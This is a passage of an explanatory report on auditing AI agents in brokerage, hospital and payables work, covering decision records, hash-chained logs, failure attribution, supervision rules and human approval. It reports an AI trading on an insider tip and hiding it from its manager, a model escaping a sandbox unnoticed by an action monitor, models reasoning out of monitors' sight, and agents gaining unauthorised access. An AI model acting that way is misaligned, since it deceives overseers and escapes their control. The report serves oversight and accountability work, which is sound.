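An agent can be consistently wrong. Another test in *DFAH-Bench* required escalation when two accounts differed by 1,000 cents or more. When the difference was 2,000 cents, a Granite model chose to investigate instead in all three runs, so it scored perfectly on agreement.

Khatchadourian also compared two automated judges that decided whether a banking agent's proposed action was allowed under invented rules. One wrote out its decision, and the other picked from fixed categories. The one that picked from categories gave its most common verdict 99 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the other, but it matched the rules in only 55 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent. A manufacturer's repeatability score would therefore not show its auditor that a control worked.

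Agreement between runs also can't show whether entries are missing from the record. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all of them from the records of 48 runs, and agreement stayed perfect because every run had lost the same entries. A check for required tools caught the deletions in the 24 runs whose task needed the tools but missed them in the other 24, where the tools were optional. Another part of the program had listed each call as it finished, and comparing each record with that list caught every deletion.

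Both lists came from the same process, so a call missing from one could also be missing from the other. A hospital can check this more reliably because it can compare its agent's trace with the chart system's access log. If the log shows 40 documents and the trace shows 38, the trace is incomplete, even if the agent looks consistent.

### Ten signals and five elements

If a decision can't be repeated, it has to be reconstructed from the stored records. Ren and colleagues reviewed studies of trading agents and noted which of ten signals each study recorded. The table lists the signals from most to least commonly recorded, with what each would show about the purchase of 1,000 shares. The last column marks the five elements that Ren and colleagues consider necessary to reconstruct a decision.

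| Signal | What it would show | One of the five? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Why the agent claimed to buy, and how sure it claimed to be | Yes |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline, its source and when it arrived | Yes |
| Model version and configuration | Which model, instructions and settings were running | Yes |
| Messages between agents | What the research agent told the trading agent | No |
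| Evaluation over time | How often earlier purchases at the same confidence turned out well | No |
| State and memory | When the agent stored its belief about the company, and what later read it | No |
| Order linked to intent | The proposal, the check against the mandate and the order that followed | Yes |
| Human intervention | Who approved, changed or stopped the order | Yes |
| External records | The exchange's or broker's own account of the trade | No |
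| Replay on identical inputs | Whether the agent buys again when it sees the same information | No |

None of the studies recorded more than three of the five elements. Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded real money, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the link from reasoning to order, but not the approvals or the policy version. The design that separates a model's proposals from a rule engine's decisions recorded the link, the approvals and the policy version, but not the inputs or the reasoning.

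This finding covers published research, not the records brokerages keep. Most of the studies were designed to measure performance and had no reason to keep files for an examiner. One person coded the studies, often from summaries, and Ren and colleagues call the results provisional. Still, the finding means that a firm can't copy a complete, tested record format from the published work.

The list of five also omits the agent's stored notes, and nobody could explain the purchase that followed the altered headline without them. A firm should treat such notes as inputs. The reasoning is the weakest of the five items because it may not describe what caused the order.

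### A minimal decision record

Ren and colleagues wrote out a full record for one fictional order. The following table adapts that record to the brokerage agent and extends it to the hospital's agent, using invented details.

| Field | Trade | Chart access |
|---|---|---|
| What started the work | The daily review of the customer's portfolio | Request PA-5512, for approval of a heart scan |
| Inputs, with times and sources | The text of the headline, the page it came from, and a price of $48 | The list of documents in the chart, and the version of each one opened |
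| Stored notes in use | "Outlook positive", written two days earlier from the headline | None |
| Configuration | Model version, instructions, tools and the settings actually sent | The same |
| Action proposed | Buy 1,000 shares for this account | Read one cardiology note for patient 48213 |
| Permission | The check against the 10 percent limit, with the holdings it used | The check that cardiology notes are on the list for heart scans |
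| Person involved | The broker who approved the order, or "none" | The nurse who reviewed the form, and any changes |
| Outcome, from another system | The exchange's report of the shares bought | The chart system's own log entry |
| Stated reasoning | Kept, and marked as the agent's account | The same |

The trade record needs the text of the headline, because a hash of the page would show that the text had changed since the purchase but not what the agent had read. The chart record can point to a numbered version of each note if the chart system keeps old versions. The hospital then does not need a second copy of the patient's data, although the full trace, if stored, will still contain one.

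An empty field can mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it, so the record should use different entries for the two. If "person involved" is blank, a reviewer can't tell whether an order went out without approval or the approval wasn't recorded. The record should also list each attempt separately. Otherwise, when an order fails and the agent tries again, the record may show only the successful attempt.

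The securities rules already require some of the fields in the trade column, chiefly the order, account, time and execution. The HIPAA rules cover the log entry in the chart column. No rule clearly requires the inputs, notes or configuration, but a reviewer would need them to explain the choice.

### Following a bad input forward

Reviews usually begin with a loss or a complaint and work back to the cause. With an agent that keeps notes, the reviewer must also work forward, because one bad input can affect many later decisions. In the example of the altered headline from Ren and colleagues, the agent stores its belief on day 1, buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders 1,000 more on day 5. On day 4 it makes an unrelated bond trade. A loss on day 9 starts the review, which would go as follows:

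1. The reviewer starts from the day 5 order and finds the stored notes that the agent had in front of it.
2. The note about the company carries a link to the headline it came from. The reviewer checks the headline against the original news feed and finds that the feed never carried it.
3. The reviewer then searches for every note that came from the headline and every order that used one of those notes. This finds the orders on days 3 and 5 and leaves out the bond trade.
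4. The firm deletes the note from the agent's working memory, so that it can't affect more trades, and keeps a copy in the records.
5. The firm compares the agent's books with the broker's statement. The agent believes it holds 3,000 shares but has only 2,800, because the last order was only partly filled.

A decision can be reconstructed if each note links to its source and each order links to the notes it used. Ren and colleagues report that none of the agent designs they reviewed records which later decisions relied on which belief.

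Corrupted memory can cause large losses. In one simulation that Ren and colleagues describe, tampering with an agent's stored state led to a 61 percent loss that the risk controls failed to stop. But in another study, the median loss from a successful attack on a trading team was zero, so a firm that investigates only losses would miss many compromised decisions.

The links show that a note was in the text the model received, not that the note affected the order. If the harness loads every note into every session, the search will flag the bond trade too. The firm can narrow the list of flagged trades with a frozen replay, running the day 5 decision 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent buys 15 times with the note and 4 times without, the note makes a purchase more likely. The firm still can't prove that the note caused the actual purchase, since the agent sometimes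 buys without it.

The same links would help the manufacturer after its auditor finds a wrong invoice. If a supplier's false letter led the agent to store a note that this supplier's surcharges need no check, the company can find every invoice the agent handled using that note. The links don't help if the agent misread a delivery note, because that error comes from the model and leaves no link to trace.

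### Finding the step that went wrong

Firms often split work among several agents, for example one that researches companies, one that trades and one that checks risk. When such a team makes a bad purchase, a reviewer wants to know where it went wrong. Researchers call this search failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method picks that step. Agent accuracy is how often the step it picks belongs to the agent that made the mistake, which is easier to get right because one agent may take many steps.

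Methods for identifying which agent and step caused a failure still perform poorly. Ren and colleagues report that on Who&When, a collection of failed runs with the faulty agent and step marked, the best early method found the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs and the right step in 14.2 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a better method, but step accuracy is still markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it compares. Longer runs usually make the task harder, because the error may be far from its effect.

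*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the low scores come from the tests' assumption that each failure has a single correct cause. The altered headline example supports this view. The research agent treated the headline as true, the trading agent didn't check it, and the risk agent let the order through. Preventing any one of these errors would have stopped the purchase, and an accident investigator would list all three. But if a test had marked the research agent's error as the cause, a method that named the risk agent's error would score zero.

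The labels are less doubtful in Who&When Pro, a newer collection of failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the 12,326 that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, although real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

A firm can use the same method in reverse by correcting one suspected step in the failed run, replaying the rest with the stored tool responses and checking whether the agents still buy. Because the agents may vary from run to run, it has to run this test several times for each suspected step. The firm therefore has a reason to keep the stored responses, even though no rule requires an agent to repeat its decisions.

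## How far a log can be believed

An examiner can reconstruct a decision from stored records only if the records are true. Suppose the brokerage agent's file on the 1,000 shares contains the order, the price, a paragraph explaining the purchase and a note that the broker approved it. The order system may have written the note when the broker clicked a button, or the agent may have written it. An examiner should trust the note far more in the first case, even if the wording is identical.

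### Grading the evidence

Auditors grade evidence by where it comes from, and a reviewer can do the same for each entry in an agent's log by asking:

- Did the agent declare this, or did something else observe it?
- Can anyone check it against an outside source?
- Who could have changed it since?

If the order system recorded the broker's click, the evidence of approval came from a system other than the agent. But no outside source can confirm that record, and an engineer with access to the database could have added it after the customer complained.

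Ren and colleagues turn similar questions into a ranking. It runs as follows, from weakest to strongest, with the purchase as the example:

| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90 percent confidence | The agent may have bought for another reason |
| Internal records | The harness's log of tool calls and stored notes | People inside the firm may be able to edit it |
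| Re-performance and stress tests | Replays with and without the headline | The decision may not repeat |
| Model inspection | A study of the model's internal activity | Vendors seldom give customers the access it needs |
| External confirmation | The exchange's report of the trade | It covers the trade but not the reason |

The lowest level corresponds to what auditors call a management representation, a statement by a company's managers about their own accounts. Auditors ask for these statements in writing but don't accept them in place of tests. Ren and colleagues propose treating agents the same way, so that no stage of an investment relies only on the agent's own report.

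The ranking measures how independent the evidence is, not how much it explains. The exchange can confirm that the firm bought 1,000 shares at $48, but it has no information about the headline. An outside source may also have an interest in the matter. The supplier's letter about the fuel surcharge comes from outside the manufacturer, yet the supplier gains $400 if the manufacturer believes it. It is also debatable whether re-performance should rank above internal records when an agent may decide differently each time, because a replay shows how the agent tends to decide, while a well-protected log shows what it received on the day.

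The agent's stated confidence is weak evidence about a single trade, but a firm can check it across many trades. If only 60 percent of the purchases the agent made with 90 percent confidence turn out well, the firm knows how much to discount the figure. In a test that Ren and colleagues describe, every model was overconfident about events after its training, and extra reasoning made the problem worse.

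Even a trustworthy log may lack the field that a reviewer needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that checking a log against a policy has three possible results: the firm complied, the firm broke the policy, or nobody can tell. Suppose the brokerage requires a broker's approval for any order above $40,000, but its log has no field for approvals. A reviewer then couldn't tell from the log whether the firm followed its policy, however many entries the log contained.

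### Rules that ask for reasons

Most of the rules on trades and patient records don't require a record of why someone acted, but a few do. FINRA's Rule 2330 requires a broker who recommends a deferred variable annuity, a complex insurance product, to document and sign the determinations behind the recommendation. Medicare's conditions for hospitals require the medical record to justify the patient's admission and support the diagnosis. Under the PCAOB's audit documentation standard, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what work the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded.

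An agent can draft any of these documents in seconds. If the broker reads the draft, agrees with it and signs it, the reasons are hers and the rule has served its purpose. If she signs without thinking, the document shows only that someone could have had a good reason. People also write down reasons after the fact without agents. Doctors often finish their notes hours after the visit, and a broker can invent a justification for a sale she made for the commission. But a person can be cross-examined about a reason she signed, while an agent's reason has to be tested in other ways.

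### Does the explanation match the cause?

An agent may misreport why it traded. In 2023, Apollo Research, a safety lab, had the language model GPT-4 play a trader under pressure to make money and gave it an insider tip. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 usually acted on the tip and seldom admitted this in its reports to the manager. The firmest instruction against illegal trading made such trades very rare but didn't eliminate them. The experiment shows that a fluent, plausible report can be false, but it is weak evidence of how often agents do this at work, because the researchers set up the temptation and the model is now obsolete.

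An explanation can also be wrong even when the model isn't hiding anything. A researcher can check an explanation by changing one input at a time and comparing the inputs that alter the answer with those the model said were important. Ren and colleagues report that AlMarri and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025 on tasks such as classifying financial data, and found that the models' explanations didn't match what drove their answers.

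Most of the recent measurements concern the reasoning that a model writes while it works, which researchers call its chain of thought. This text is better evidence than a report written afterwards if the model has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem and can't easily leave things out. In mid-2025 both conditions seemed to hold. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several labs, said that language models could do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only when they wrote it out, but warned that new training methods could change this.

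The first condition has weakened a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new models before their release. Its report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about six minutes.

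Deciding whether to accept a $400 surcharge is hardly more difficult than a six-minute competition math problem, although time spent on competition math isn't directly comparable to time spent on office work. The payables agent may therefore decide before it writes anything, and its written reasoning may be an explanation added afterward.

The evidence on the second condition is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models could shape their reasoning on request in only 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases. One request was to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a summary by the researchers, adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such requests 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 percent of the time in its final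 answer. Models that have this much trouble leaving a word out of their reasoning would presumably also have trouble hiding a motive there.

Taylor and colleagues found that recent models are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle when it runs to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines the causes. Models that predict text better, or that have certain design changes, can do more without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. The March study had found that control fell with more reinforcement learning, so the effect of this training is unsettled. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect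 proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

None of these studies measured how often an agent matching invoices or trading shares gives a false reason. AISI explicitly told the models in its tests to leave something out, and its report has no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. A firm therefore can't give an error rate for its agent's explanations. A stored explanation may suggest where to look, but it can't prove why the agent acted.

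### Why the reasoning is still worth keeping

The case for keeping stated reasoning starts with the 2023 experiment, in which the model's working notes discussed the insider tip that its report to the manager left out. A firm that had saved only the report would have had a false reason on file and no record of the real one.

Reasoning also helps reviewers who already have a complete log of actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found in December 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In AISI's tests, researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while another program monitored their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts carried out by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its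 safeguards off succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The test shows that monitoring actions isn't enough, but not that reading the reasoning would have caught the remaining escapes.

A false explanation is useful too. If the agent's reasoning cites a rise in profits but the harness's log shows that the agent never opened the company's accounts, the reviewer has a contradiction to investigate. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) makes the wider legal argument that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

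A firm can get more from an agent's reasoning by asking it questions soon after it acts. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 post, found that monitoring worked better when the researchers asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote while answering. The brokerage could ask its agent about every large purchase and store the replies, along with the reasoning behind them if the vendor releases it. An examiner who asks the same questions three years later may be asking a different model, and the answers would be written then, not at the time of the purchase.

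Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method improved monitoring in all three models it was applied to, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. However, reasoning that predicts an answer didn't necessarily cause it. A brokerage that rents its model also can't retrain the model.

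An agent's reasoning may match its behaviour without revealing the harm a supervisor cares about. Ren and colleagues describe a study of pricing agents in which the model whose reasoning was most faithful to its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. A regulator looking for collusion would have had to examine the prices.

### What the law says about altered records

Before 2023, Rule 17a-4(f) let broker-dealers keep electronic records only in write-once storage. The amendment published in the Federal Register (2022) added the option of a system that can re-create altered records, known as the audit-trail alternative. The SEC explained that the alternative would let many firms use the systems on which they already run their business. Such a system has to preserve a complete time-stamped trail that contains:

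- every change to a record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record
- "if applicable, the identity of the individual" who did it
- any other information needed to keep the trail reliable and re-create the original

The item on identity fits agents badly because an agent isn't an individual. When an agent changes a customer's file, a firm could argue that the item doesn't apply and leave the name blank. The trail would then show that the file changed at 14:07 but not what changed it. The rule allows a firm to avoid this gap by recording the agent's identifier and the person who started the agent.

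The rule protects a record once the system stores it. If the harness discards its own log and stores a summary the agent wrote, write-once storage will preserve only the agent's account of the run, unaltered for years.

HIPAA's integrity standard, section 164.312(c) of the Security Rule, requires a hospital to protect ePHI from improper alteration or destruction. It also calls for an electronic mechanism to confirm that nobody has altered the data without authority. This mechanism is "addressable", meaning a hospital may use another measure if it documents why the mechanism isn't reasonable. The standard doesn't mention logs, but a log entry showing that patient 48213 has a cardiology note is arguably ePHI itself, and the hospital would be wise to treat it that way.

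One criterion in a federal certification programme for health-record software requires that the software be unable to change, overwrite or delete its own audit log, and able to detect whether someone else has altered it. HHS's final rule of October 2026 cut the programme's requirements, so a hospital should ask its supplier whether the version it runs still has this protection. The criterion covers only the chart system's log. The agent's trace is usually kept in the harness or by a vendor, where the certificate doesn't apply.

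Section 802 of SOX provides for up to 20 years in prison for anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. An employee who told an agent to rewrite its trace before an SEC examination would be as liable as one who edited the file by hand. If the payables agent's entry "fuel surcharge agreed" is false but no one intended to deceive, it is not a crime under this section.

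### How a hash chain works

Software can also make changes detectable, whatever the storage, because a hash no longer matches a text that someone has altered. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a small open-source library that links log entries by their hashes:

h(k) = SHA-256(entry(k) + h(k−1))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and h(k−1) is the hash of the previous entry. For the brokerage agent, the chain would work like this:

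1. The harness logs the first event, a price of $48. No earlier hash exists, so it joins the entry to a fixed starting word and computes hash A.
2. It logs the check against the customer's 10 percent limit, joins that entry to A and computes hash B.
3. It logs the order for 1,000 shares, joins that entry to B and computes hash C.
4. A reviewer later runs a program that repeats the calculation from the beginning. If every hash matches, the entries still fit together.
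5. Suppose someone has changed the limit in the second entry to 15 percent. The entry no longer produces B. If the culprit replaces B with the correct new hash, the third entry fails instead, because its hash depends on the old B. The program reports the first entry that doesn't match.

A hash chain doesn't stop a culprit who can rewrite the whole file, because they can quickly recompute every later hash and the forged chain will pass. They could also delete the order and everything after it, and the shorter chain would pass too. The remedy is to keep some of the evidence out of the culprit's reach, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services. If the brokerage sent its latest hash to such a service every hour, a later forger could escape detection only by altering entries made since the last submission.

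Nian and colleagues rank logs from unprotected to append-only (the system refuses to delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. Their survey covers research rather than commercial products. Few of the approaches in it offer any of the stronger protections, and only two have tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The ranking is a useful guide, but the setting can reverse it. An append-only log on write-once storage may be safer than a hash chain in a file that any engineer can edit. A signature's reliability also depends on how well access to the signing key is controlled.

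The added delay is a poor reason not to keep signed, chained records. Nian and colleagues report a system that checks each tool call against a policy before it runs and then stores such a record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about 0.17 seconds to a task with 20 tool calls, while a single model call typically takes between one and 30 seconds.

A chain can't make a false entry true. Ojewale and colleagues also caution that an audit trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another. If the log shows the altered headline and then the purchase, the reviewer still has to work out whether the headline led to the purchase.

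### Who can write to the log, and who holds it

The harness should write the log under a login that the agent can't use. Ren and colleagues class a record as self-report if the agent can rewrite it, however detailed the record is. O'Keefe and Winter recount several incidents in 2026 in which agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems, so a firm shouldn't rely on telling the agent to leave the log alone.

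A log that the agent can't write to may still contain false statements, because it records the words the agent chooses to send to other systems. If the payables agent posts "fuel surcharge agreed", an accurate log proves that the agent wrote those words, but not that anyone agreed to the surcharge.

A log that only a vendor holds is weak for a different reason. If the vendor's agent opened the wrong charts, the vendor has an interest in what the trace shows. It may also delete traces on its own schedule, and the hospital can't tell whether the copy it receives matches the original. Paragraph (i) of Rule 17a-4 gives broker-dealers some protection by requiring outside companies that hold a firm's required records to promise regulators access to them. The SEC treats that paragraph as separate from the audit-trail alternative, so a firm's choice of storage doesn't remove the duty. But the paragraph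 helps only if the traces are required records, which is unsettled.

Customers often can't get a model's exact reasoning. Rival developers can train their own models on it, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats protecting it as a safety matter. Vendors therefore commonly give customers a summary. The reasoning the brokerage stores for its agent may be another model's paraphrase, which is one step further from the cause of the trade than the original reasoning.

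The hospital can guard against later changes to the vendor's trace without storing the whole trace, which would mean keeping a second copy of the patient's notes. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the vendor send signed references with a hash of the material. In a dispute, the vendor would have to produce text that matches the hash, so it couldn't alter the trace undetected. But the hash doesn't show whether the trace was complete when the vendor made it, and the hospital can't recover a deleted trace from the hash. The contract still has to say how long the vendor must keep the trace.

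Evidence from the recipient of an agent's action is better still, and Ren and colleagues point to work on receipts that the recipient signs. An insurer, for example, could sign a receipt for the exact form it received, and the agent, the hospital and the vendor could not then alter that form unnoticed. But the insurer has to agree to do this, and its receipt would cover only the form, not which charts the agent read before sending it.

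If the logs are gone, the text that agents wrote can sometimes help. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which part of a report. In tests with teams of four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87 percent of the tokens correctly. When the researchers removed every agent's identifier, the method's score for naming the right agent was 21 to 24 percent. Other methods did much worse, but random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time.

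## Which person answers for the agent

Suppose the brokerage's log is complete and accurate, and it shows that the agent bought the 1,000 shares outside the customer's mandate. The firm is liable to the customer and answerable to its regulators, and nobody seriously argues that blaming the software would excuse it. Utah wrote this principle into its October 2026 agreement with a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause.

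The rules also require individual people to supervise or sign, and some can be punished personally. A supervisor who could lose her licence has a personal reason to look closely, and investigators can question her, whereas a firm pays a fine out of its shareholders' money. When an agent takes over someone's work, the firm stays liable, but these personal duties may no longer fall on anyone.

### Supervising a trader that isn't a person

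FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a firm to supervise "each associated person" and to assign every registered person to a supervisor. An agent is neither, so the rule doesn't require the firm to assign it a supervisor.

Another paragraph covers the agent's trades, whether a person or software chose them. It requires the firm's procedures to have a registered principal review all transactions in its securities business and leave written evidence of the review. A registered principal is a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam and whom FINRA can fine, suspend or bar. The review may be risk-based, so the principal need not examine each trade in detail if the firm's system directs attention to the areas with the most numerous and serious risks. The principal may therefore have supervised the purchase properly without seeing it.

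The rule also bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, except where a firm's size or the supervisor's position makes separate supervision impossible. Suppose a broker chooses the agent, writes its instructions and checks its trades every evening. The firm would justify using the agent under her discretionary authority by calling it her tool, but then the trades are her own and someone else has to review them. If the firm says instead that she supervises the agent, it concedes that the agent made the decisions, so it can't also call the agent her tool for the same trades.

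For emails and internal messages, the record of a review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". This standard doesn't apply to trades, but a firm could reasonably adopt it for approvals of an agent's orders. A firm must also be able to determine from its records the names of the people who prepared and reviewed outgoing correspondence. If an agent wrote the email, the firm has no obvious person to name as its preparer.

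### Registering the people who build the program

FINRA already requires associated persons to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares and similar securities, or if they supervise or direct that work from day to day. It announced the rule in Regulatory Notice 16-21 in 2016, and the rule took effect in January 2017. Registration requires an exam on the trading rules. Before the rule took effect, a programmer could write code that sent thousands of orders without having to learn the rules on manipulation.

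The rule counts an automated system that generates orders as an algorithmic strategy, so it appears to cover the brokerage agent. It is less clear who would have to register. The vendor's researchers trained the model and may have influenced its choices more than anyone else, but they aren't associated persons of the brokerage. The people at the firm who might have to register include the engineer who built the harness, the employee who wrote the standing instructions and the manager who set the limits.

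Changing one paragraph of instructions could affect the agent's purchases more than months of programming would. Given the rule's purpose, whoever writes that paragraph should probably register, although a firm that sees instructions as just settings might disagree.

Registration shows that a qualified person was responsible for building the program, but not that anyone was monitoring it on the day of the trade. The developer's name doesn't appear on the order. CME's operator ID identifies the person monitoring the program, but not the person who built it. A firm could record both names in its register next to the agent's version number.

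### Sanctions and signatures in healthcare

HIPAA requires a hospital to name an official responsible for its security policies and to appropriately sanction members of its workforce who break them. The workforce consists of employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under the hospital's direct control. The hospital can't apply these sanctions to a software agent, although it can switch the agent off.

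Suppose the agent opens 803 charts for 800 requests. The nurses only asked for forms, the engineers built what the hospital ordered, and no policy required the privacy office to compare the two numbers. The hospital may have violated HIPAA, but it has nobody to sanction because nobody broke a policy. Punishing a nurse for a database query she neither wrote nor saw would be unfair and wouldn't prevent the next error. The hospital would do better to assign someone to check the agent's access, and give that person enough time and the authority to switch the agent off.

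Prescriptions depend more directly on one person, the prescriber who signs them. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has the strictest signing rules, which cover controlled drugs such as opioids. Since 2010, doctors have been able to sign these prescriptions electronically with two of the following: something they know, such as a password; something they are, such as a fingerprint; and something they have, such as a device separate from the computer. They may not lend the device to anyone.

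An assistant may fill in the prescription, but only the doctor may sign it. The DEA calls such an assistant an "agent", meaning a person. A doctor can sign several prescriptions at once only if they are all for the same patient.

The log from the DEA's method is strong evidence that a particular doctor deliberately signed a prescription for a particular patient. A software agent with only her password could not sign, because it would lack the second proof of identity. The log doesn't show whether she read the prescription, or how carefully.

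### Does human approval work?

Firms often respond to these gaps by having a person approve what the agent proposes. The argument for this runs as follows.

1. The reviewer sees what matters to the decision.
2. The reviewer has time to consider it.
3. The reviewer would sometimes refuse.
4. So an approval shows that a responsible person judged the action.

Reviewers often see too little to notice what an agent left out. A nurse who checks a form for an insurer can compare each statement on it with the patient's chart, but she can't tell from the form whether the agent omitted a test result that weakens the case for the treatment. To find out, she would have to read the chart herself, which is the work the hospital gave to the agent.

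If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing every action takes about 333 hours, the work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts with no breaks. The actions may also come in bursts. If 3,000 of them fell in the first half hour of trading, it would take 200 reviewers to keep up. At six seconds per review, two or three people could get through the whole day's actions, but six seconds is barely enough to read an order.

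The best recent evidence on whether reviewers refuse an agent's requests comes from programming. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are safe.

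For a controlled test by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

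An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier had let through, so using both would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because the classifier lets customers run its agent for longer without interruption. The paid testers also had less to lose than a broker whose registration is at stake, and they weren't protecting their own work. But Anthropic describes them as professional testers, the commands were clearly dangerous, and people usually pay more attention when they know they are being evaluated. Even if a brokerage's reviewers caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half.

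Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of them probably just want a different approach, so this isn't a rate of errors caught. Still, it suggests that reviewers exercise more judgment over one plan than over fifty separate steps. A broker might do better to approve the agent's proposed portfolio changes once a day than to approve each order separately.

Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can change files and programs. A firm that relies on approval as a control shouldn't let reviewers turn it off.

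Doctors can also defer to a machine, even after training. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received only correct recommendations, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

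The trial was small and used written cases and a model that is now old. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better alone. When the advice was wrong, the doctors didn't fully correct it, although they still got much of the reasoning right. A doctor's signature on an agent's proposal is therefore evidence that the doctor used some judgment, but not that the judgment was independent.

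### Three ways to arrange the review

A firm can have people approve each action beforehand, check a sample afterward, or look only at exceptions that software flags. The table is based on 10,000 actions a day, a 5 percent sample, and rules that flag 2 percent of actions. Because there are so few exceptions, each gets ten minutes of review instead of two.

| Design | Reviewers needed | What the log proves about one action |
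|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | About 42 | A named person allowed it beforehand |
| Sample checked afterward | About 2 | For one action in 20, that a person checked it later |
| Exceptions only | About 4 | That it passed the rules, or that a person decided |

A 5 percent sample would miss a single bad order 95 percent of the time, but it is much better at finding a repeated fault. If the agent made the same mistake ten times a day, five days of samples would have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one of the 50 bad orders, though the firm would already have sent them.

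The exceptions design depends on what the software flags. Claude Code's automatic mode works roughly this way. A classifier checks each action, and the tool goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In the controlled test, the classifier let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. In later tests with attacks built to defeat it, it missed 7 percent even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Ordinary code is a better filter than a classifier for a customer's 10 percent limit on one company, because it can check the limit exactly.

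Reviewing only exceptions, perhaps with a small random sample, best fits FINRA's risk-based approach to review. But a firm with discretionary accounts can't rely on this alone, because Rule 3260 separately requires it to approve each discretionary order promptly in writing. If 2,000 of the 10,000 actions were such orders, the approvals, at two minutes each, would take eight or nine people. The firm would also have to decide what to record about each approval.

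A useful approval record would include what the reviewer's screen showed, when the proposal appeared, when the reviewer decided, which source documents they opened and what they changed. The firm could also plant wrong proposals among the real ones, as Anthropic did, and block them from running if a reviewer approved them. The share that reviewers caught would be a far better measure of how well the control works than an approval rate.

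### Utah's acne prescriptions

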